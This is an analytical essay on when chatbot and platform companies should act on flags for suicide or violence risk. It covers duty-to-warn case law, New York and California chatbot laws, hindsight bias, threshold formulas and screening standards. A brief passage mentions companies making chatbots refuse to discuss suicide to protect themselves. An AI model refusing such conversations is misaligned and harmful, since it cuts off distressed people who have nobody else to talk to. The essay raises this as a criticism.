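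A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways. People tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, and Rottenberg used it as a therapist she called Harry. The company can also read the conversation, and may be the only one able to report a threat.

The differences between a therapist and a platform matter at least as much as the similarities. A therapist has assessed the patient, knows who they are and can ask what they meant. A court can use professional standards to decide what the therapist should have recognised, but no comparable standard exists for a reviewer reading flagged chats. A therapist also sees perhaps a few dozen patients, so it is realistic to require them to consider each threat carefully. A social network is even less like a therapist, because most of its users are writing to one another.

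OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

*Tarasoff* also does not apply easily to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself. The court gave confidentiality more weight when only the patient was in danger, although a psychiatrist who treats a suicidal patient carelessly can still be liable for malpractice. Judge Richard Seeborg drew a related distinction in a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI. He refused to pause the case in favour of related state proceedings, partly because the risks a company knew about may differ between harm to others and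 self-harm (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist called the police, but Tarasoff was still killed. A company that reports a threat likewise depends on someone else to use the information well.

### What the chatbot laws require

New York and California have set by law what chatbot companies must do for suicidal users, without waiting for courts to decide. Under New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, companies that offer AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer users who express them to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

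California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, bars a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The company must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must also report its number of referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Moen counts three states with laws on how chatbots must respond in a crisis.

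| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reasonable efforts required | Implied by the duty to refer |
| Required response | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Public reporting | None | Published protocol and annual count of referrals |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | People injured by a violation |

New York's detection requirement removes the legal advantage of not looking for at-risk users, at least for the chatbots it covers. Both laws target chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with the user, and courts may have to decide how far they apply to general-purpose chatbots. Neither law covers a social network that scans ordinary posts.

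Neither law requires companies to alert relatives or the police, which limits the harm a false alarm can do. But a company can comply by repeating the same helpline number to someone who ignores it. California's annual count would include each repetition as a referral, without showing whether the person ever contacted the helpline. By that measure, the more than 100 suggestions that OpenAI says Adam Raine received would make the company appear to have done a lot to help him.

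### Hindsight and shared blame

People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, LaBine and LaBine (1996) gave people accounts of a therapist dealing with a potentially dangerous patient. Those who read that the patient later became violent thought the violence was more foreseeable and the therapist more negligent, although the therapist's actions were the same in every account.

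Suppose 1,000 users describe violence as vividly as the Tumbler Ridge user did, and one of them later kills someone. To people who read that user's conversation afterwards, it looks like an obvious warning, but the reviewers saw it among 999 others much like it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts there were, so it is hard to judge how unusual the Tumbler Ridge account should have seemed. Still, hindsight doesn't explain the whole dispute, because some employees wanted to call the police at the time.

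An investigator could reduce hindsight bias by giving independent experts a set of old cases with the outcomes removed, including the missed case and many that ended harmlessly. If most of the experts would have reported the missed case but few of the other cases, the original decision was probably a mistake. If they would have reported nearly all the cases or nearly none, we can infer little from the outcome about the reviewer's judgement.

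Responsibility is also spread over many people, which lets each blame someone else. Designers choose the data, the threshold and the available responses. Reviewers interpret individual cases. Executives set the policy, pay for the staff and may overrule both. Even the careful reviewers in the worked example wrongly dismiss 135 correct flags. Blaming a reviewer for one of those would be unfair unless the reviewer had ignored something colleagues would normally catch.

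Whoever had both the information and the power to change the outcome usually bears the most responsibility. In the Raine case, that points to the people who decided what would happen after repeated flags. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it points to whoever rejected the call to contact police, though the two sides dispute who that was. A company could prevent such disputes by recording who made each decision and why.

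Outsiders would still need access to those records. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are the people who make money from them. A public body could investigate serious missed cases the way air accident investigators study crashes, looking for causes before anyone assigns blame.

### Will liability produce defensive alerts?

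Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests that do more to protect the doctor than the patient. A company that fears lawsuits over missed cases has a similar reason to send too many alerts. A grieving family can point to a flag that nobody acted on, while someone who had an unnecessary visit from the police is unlikely to sue and may never learn what prompted it. Most of the harm from false alarms therefore falls on users rather than the company.

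A company could protect itself in other ways that help users even less. It might show a helpline after every sad message, have the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, or close the accounts of people who mention it. Each leaves a record that the company did something, but refusals and closed accounts can cut off people who have nobody else to talk to.

There is some evidence that a legal duty to warn can backfire. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states with different versions of the Tarasoff rule and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have told their therapists less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, and it concerns homicide, not suicide. But a duty on platforms could backfire in either way, since users can say less and companies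 can ban them.

Removing all liability would leave families with no way to hold a careless company accountable and little chance of learning what its staff knew. Courts and lawmakers could instead ask whether the company had tested its detector, employed enough reviewers, and followed a published procedure that outside experts considered sound. A company that had done these things would not be liable merely because it misjudged one case. The same standard should apply to false alarms, so that a company can also be held liable for sending police to someone's home on weak evidence.

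## How sure must a system be before it acts?

How much evidence a company needs before acting depends on what it plans to do, as it does for doctors. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that a doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A formula from medical decision-making expresses this reasoning as a rule that also works for flags.

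### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a flagged user is at risk. Contact brings an average benefit B to a person who is at risk and an average harm H to a person who is not. B is a net figure, so it already allows for any harm that contact does to people at risk. The rule follows in three steps:

1. The expected benefit of contact is p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H.
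2. Contact is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H.
3. Solving for p gives the threshold: act if p is greater than H ÷ (H + B).

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H). The two forms are equivalent, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). The table below uses invented values, with B fixed at 200.

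| Response | H | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline notice | 1 | 0.5% |
| Message from a counsellor | 5 | 2.4% |
| Alert to a friend or relative | 20 | 9.1% |
| Police visit | 100 | 33% |

Before human review, about 12 per cent of flags in the worked example were correct, which is enough for the first three responses but far too few for a police visit. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* recommends judging such programmes by their net benefit, which is the number of correct flags minus a weighted number of false alarms. With these values, the weight is H ÷ B. For helpline notices, the net benefit is 1,350 − 9,985 × 0.005, or about 1,300. For police visits, it is 1,350 − 9,985 × 0.5, or about −3,640, so visits would do much more harm than good.

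The company therefore needs different thresholds for different responses. A 0.5 per cent threshold for everything would send the police to thousands of people who were in no danger, while a 33 per cent threshold would withhold notices from many people they could help.

The 12 per cent figure is also an average. Some flagged users will be at much higher risk than others, so the company should apply the rule to each user's own estimated probability. Seyedsalehi and Fazel favour such estimates over sorting people into "high risk" and "low risk". The estimates must be well calibrated, meaning that about 40 in 100 people with a score of 40 per cent are at risk.

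Under this rule, a company sometimes needs no flag. A permanent helpline link in a menu might do so little harm that H is 0.1. The threshold would then be 0.05 per cent, which is below the base rate of 0.15 per cent, so the company should offer the link to everyone. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) make a similar argument about psychiatry in *Pokorny's complaint*. They cite a 1983 study in which 96.3 per cent of high-risk predictions were false alarms, and conclude that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

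### What is the probability about?

In the worked example, 55 per cent of the flags that remained after human review were right. Sending the police to all of those users would be a mistake, even though 55 per cent is above the threshold for a police visit. It is the probability that a user has shown signs of planning, whereas a police visit helps mainly if an attempt is close. If 1 in 20 people with signs of planning would attempt suicide within a day, the probability that a flagged user would do so is less than 3 per cent.

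In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) modelled a risk assessment of typical accuracy for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. For each correct prediction, it would raise about 77 false alarms when predicting suicide within a year and about 4,600 when predicting suicide within a day. The assessment is equally accurate in both cases, but far fewer patients die by suicide in a day than in a year. A company therefore needs evidence that the danger is immediate, such as a description of an attempt in progress, before it calls the police.

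Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability (p) and the benefit (B). If a company has already lowered p because few people who show signs of planning suicide make an attempt, it should not also lower B for that reason.

### When the benefit is uncertain

Keeping B at 200 for every response makes the effect of H easy to see, but it overstates the benefit of the helpline notice. A police visit that interrupts an attempt may save a life, while many people will ignore a notice. If the average benefit of a notice were only 2, its threshold would be 33 per cent, the same as for a police visit, even though the notice does much less harm.

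A company that is unsure of B can use the average of its possible values. If B is equally likely to be 200 or 0, the average is 100, and the thresholds rise to about 1 per cent for a notice and 50 per cent for a police visit. If B is zero, the threshold is 100 per cent, so the company should never act.

If B is negative, contact harms the people it is meant to help and is not justified at any probability. The formula fails in this case because, with B at −50 and H at 1, it gives a threshold of about −2 per cent, which would seem to permit contact with everyone. A company must therefore have reason to believe that B is positive before it uses the rule. The trial in which an offer of skills training was followed by more self-harm shows that a company cannot infer this from its good intentions.

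The 0.8 per cent threshold mentioned earlier, for safety planning and phone calls, comes from *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) and takes account of money as well as health. By the paper's figures, that means contacting about 750 people to prevent one attempt. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs about eleven times as much but prevents more attempts, was 1.7 per cent. Halving the assumed benefits doubled both thresholds.

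Doctors accept thresholds like these elsewhere in medicine, although they may look low. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with a common heart rhythm disorder once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6 to 2 per cent.

A platform can't simply adopt the figure of 0.8 per cent. Ross and colleagues assumed that phone calls reduce suicide attempts by 17 per cent, an estimate from trials of patients admitted to an emergency department after an attempt. They acknowledged that nobody had tested such help on outpatients whom a health system had sought out. The outreach trial has since tested this and found no clear benefit from care management. Ross and colleagues also had no data on harms such as stigma, so their thresholds mostly reflect cost.

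### Who sets the values?

A company's actions imply a view of B and H even if nobody has written the numbers down. If it sent the police to everyone it flagged when only 12 per cent of flags were right, it would be acting as if one correct visit outweighed more than seven mistaken ones. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI offers a chance to make such values explicit, instead of leaving them unspoken or letting medical professionals alone decide them.

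Users will disagree about the values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula to represent how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment. Someone whom the police have mistreated might consider a mistaken visit five times as bad as the table assumes, which would raise H to 500 and the threshold to 71 per cent. For someone who would merely be embarrassed, H might be 20 and the threshold 9 per cent. A platform can take these differences into account by asking users in advance which responses they would accept. It still needs a default for people who don't answer, and Nguyen and colleagues think that users and experts should help set such thresholds.

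### Whose benefit and whose harm?

The formula adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. In medicine, the patient who bears the risk is usually the one who stands to gain. A patient who takes malaria drugs before a diagnosis is confirmed accepts some side effects for the chance of a cure. But a person whom the police visit by mistake gains nothing from someone else's rescue.

One defence is that nobody knows in advance whom the software will flag. Any user might one day need rescuing or suffer a false alarm, so everyone could reasonably accept the same policy. This argument works only if people's chances of benefit and harm are roughly similar, and those chances probably differ for some groups.

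Research by Coley and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2021), suggests that suicide prediction models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native people. Suppose a score of 40 per cent is right on average, but only 20 per cent of people in one group with that score are at risk. A police visit would then meet the 33 per cent threshold on average but not for members of that group. They may also face more harm from the visit if police are more likely to use force against them.

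Separate thresholds by race would be hard to defend, because the company would have to record or guess each user's race and use it to decide who gets help. The company would do better to test its software on each group and make the response safer for everyone. If mental health workers responded instead of the police and H fell from 100 to 20, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent.

The formula also leaves out limits on staff. It shows whether a response is worthwhile, but not which worthwhile responses should come first. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* notes that health systems choose their thresholds partly by how many patients they can handle. If reviewers in the worked example could read only 2,000 of the 11,335 flags, the company would have to raise its threshold for review and would miss more people at risk. The higher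 threshold would reflect the company's budget, not a judgment that the other 9,335 people needed no help, so the company could still show them a helpline notice.

### Can a life be weighed against embarrassment?

Some people will object to making this calculation at all, because death is final, while a person can recover from an unnecessary visit. They think a system should act whenever a life might be at stake. Teismann and colleagues describe a version of this argument by Obegi, who applies the precautionary principle to suicide. Under this principle, when a threat is serious and plausible but nobody can measure it, the case for acting rests on a value judgment that doing nothing is unacceptable.

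The objection is too strong if taken literally. If no amount of harm could outweigh a chance of saving a life, B would be infinite and the threshold would be zero. The company would then have to send the police to all 1,000,000 users, since any of them might be in danger.

False alarms can also lead to deaths. In the Pennsylvania study, admission to hospital raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose by about one percentage point in borderline cases. If the effect were the same for people admitted because of a flag, every 100 admissions would cause about one extra death. Some people also avoid calling helplines because they fear the police, and a reviewer busy with a false alarm may reach a real emergency too late.

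Embarrassment alone is a poor reason to withhold a mild response from someone who may be in serious danger. Obegi's principle supports more care as the danger grows. But Teismann and colleagues point out that most people with severe suicidal thoughts will not die in the near future, so severity alone does not justify forcing someone into hospital.

### What existing standards require

Medicine has long had rules for looking for illness in people who have not asked for help. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* explains that a screening test should do more good than harm because people have not requested it. In 1968 the World Health Organization published Wilson and Jungner's ten principles for screening, which *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* (2025) still treats as the framework for screening newborns. The right-hand column applies these principles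 to automated outreach.

| Wilson and Jungner's principle | Does outreach for suicide risk meet it? |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Yes |
| An accepted treatment exists | Partly; few trials have tested help for flagged users |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Only in some places |
| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Often, but some attempts come without warning |
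| A suitable test exists | Perhaps for mild responses |
| The population finds the test acceptable | Unclear; many users don't know about it |
| Researchers understand how the condition develops | Partly |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No; companies differ |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending | Unknown |
| The search for cases is continuous | Yes |

Automated outreach is only partly comparable to medical screening, because screening looks for disease in people without symptoms, while someone who writes about suicide may already be in distress. Still, a health service would struggle to justify a national screening programme with so many gaps.

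The closest existing standard for digital monitoring comes from research. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) covers studies that use phones or wearable devices to follow people at risk. The panel included scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and people who had been suicidal. Its members answered a survey anonymously, met for a day to discuss the results and then answered a revised version. Consensus required agreement of at least 70 per cent.

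The panel agreed that an automated message is enough for people at low or moderate risk, but that researchers should contact people at high risk directly and respond to signs of imminent risk within 12 hours, while OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour. The panel split evenly on police welfare checks. Some members thought the police should be the last resort and noted that these checks are more dangerous for racial and ethnic minorities.

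All the experts thought participants should know before they join that their answers might lead researchers to break confidentiality, and that they should not rely on the study to keep them alive. The panel also wanted researchers to agree with each participant on a plan for what to do if that person stopped answering messages. Platforms rarely do any of this. The panel could not agree on how to separate low, moderate, high and imminent risk, and Nock and colleagues acknowledge that it did not discuss social media enough.

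Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 paper on companion chatbots comes closest to the threshold formula. They argue that the evidence required should rise with the intrusiveness and consequences of a response, as it does in the formula when H rises. They add that software alone should never justify a high-stakes step. The formula has no such limit and would let software call the police whenever its estimate was high enough. The limit makes sense because the estimate may be wrong, and a company that relies on it alone has no independent check.

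### Matching the response to severity

Krishnan and colleagues link each of their four grades of severity to what a clinician would do. The last column lists what a platform could do.

| The post contains | A clinician would | A platform could |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk | Make sure resources are available | Keep helplines easy to find |
| Passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress | Talk to the person, make a safety plan and follow up | Show a notice and offer a chat with a counsellor |
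| Active thoughts with signs of planning | Evaluate the person promptly and consider more intensive care | Put the case before a reviewer at once, and alert a nominated contact if there is one |
| A past or imminent attempt | Treat it as an emergency | Have a reviewer call emergency services if the danger is immediate |

The top grade covers both past and imminent attempts, so a platform would have to separate them before it called anyone. Current software is not reliable enough to choose the response by itself. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.86 at separating the two higher grades from the two lower ones on the Reddit posts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 on a second set of 405 short statements written by clinicians. It rated too many of the less serious statements as severe.

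Severity also does not determine whether to act against someone's wishes. Teismann and colleagues discuss a proposal by Large and Ryan that coercion is justified only when a person lacks the capacity to decide. A clinician assesses capacity by checking whether the person understands the situation, sees how it applies to them, can weigh the options and can express a consistent choice. A reviewer can hardly judge any of these from a post, which is another reason to talk to the user first.

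### Asking the user first

A company can get better evidence with little effort by asking a question. Suppose that the company in the worked example asks everyone it flags whether they are planning suicide. If 70 per cent of those with signs of planning say yes, along with 5 per cent of the others, about 65 per cent of the people who say yes will have been flagged correctly, compared with 4 per cent of those who say no. By the thresholds in the first table, 4 per cent is still enough for a notice or a message from a counsellor, but no longer enough for an alert to a relative.

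The company could respect a user's denial without treating it as proof that they are safe. It should skip the question only when waiting for an answer would be dangerous.

### What can human reviewers add?

Reviewers can recognise a poem, a joke or a quotation that the software has misread, but they are much less likely to know what a person will do next. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions about which patients would harm themselves after leaving hospital. The clinicians had rated 70 per cent of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80 per cent of those they rated as high risk did not harm themselves. These clinicians had met their patients, so a reviewer who has only read a conversation is unlikely to do better.

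Human review gives a company more confidence about what a message means than about whether its writer will attempt suicide. Krishnan and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who see too many false alarms become less attentive to real ones.

### Correcting mistakes and publishing errors

If a company tells anyone else about a flag, it should tell the user what it disclosed, to whom and why. The user should be able to appeal the flag to a person who can correct it. McKernan and colleagues recommend that hospitals let clinicians correct the software's mistakes, and that patients' consent to monitoring expire so that hospitals must ask again. Platforms could adopt both practices for their users.

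A company should delete flags that prove wrong and keep the others only as long as it needs them. Nguyen and colleagues worry that lasting profiles of users' vulnerabilities could turn safety monitoring into surveillance, or help a company keep people engaged. The company can still track its errors by keeping an anonymous count of wrong flags after it deletes the users' details.

With those counts, a company could publish, for each kind of response, how many flags it raised, how many its reviewers rejected, and how the results differed by language and group. For police visits, it should also publish what responders found, when they are willing to share it. California's annual count of referrals will include none of this.

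Missed cases are harder to count because the detector hasn't flagged them. In the worked example, it misses 150 people among 988,665 unflagged users, so a random check of 10,000 of them would find only one or two. The company could find more by checking mostly users whose scores fell just below the threshold, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. But reviewers would have to read the private conversations of unflagged users, so the company should use only those of users who have agreed to such checks.
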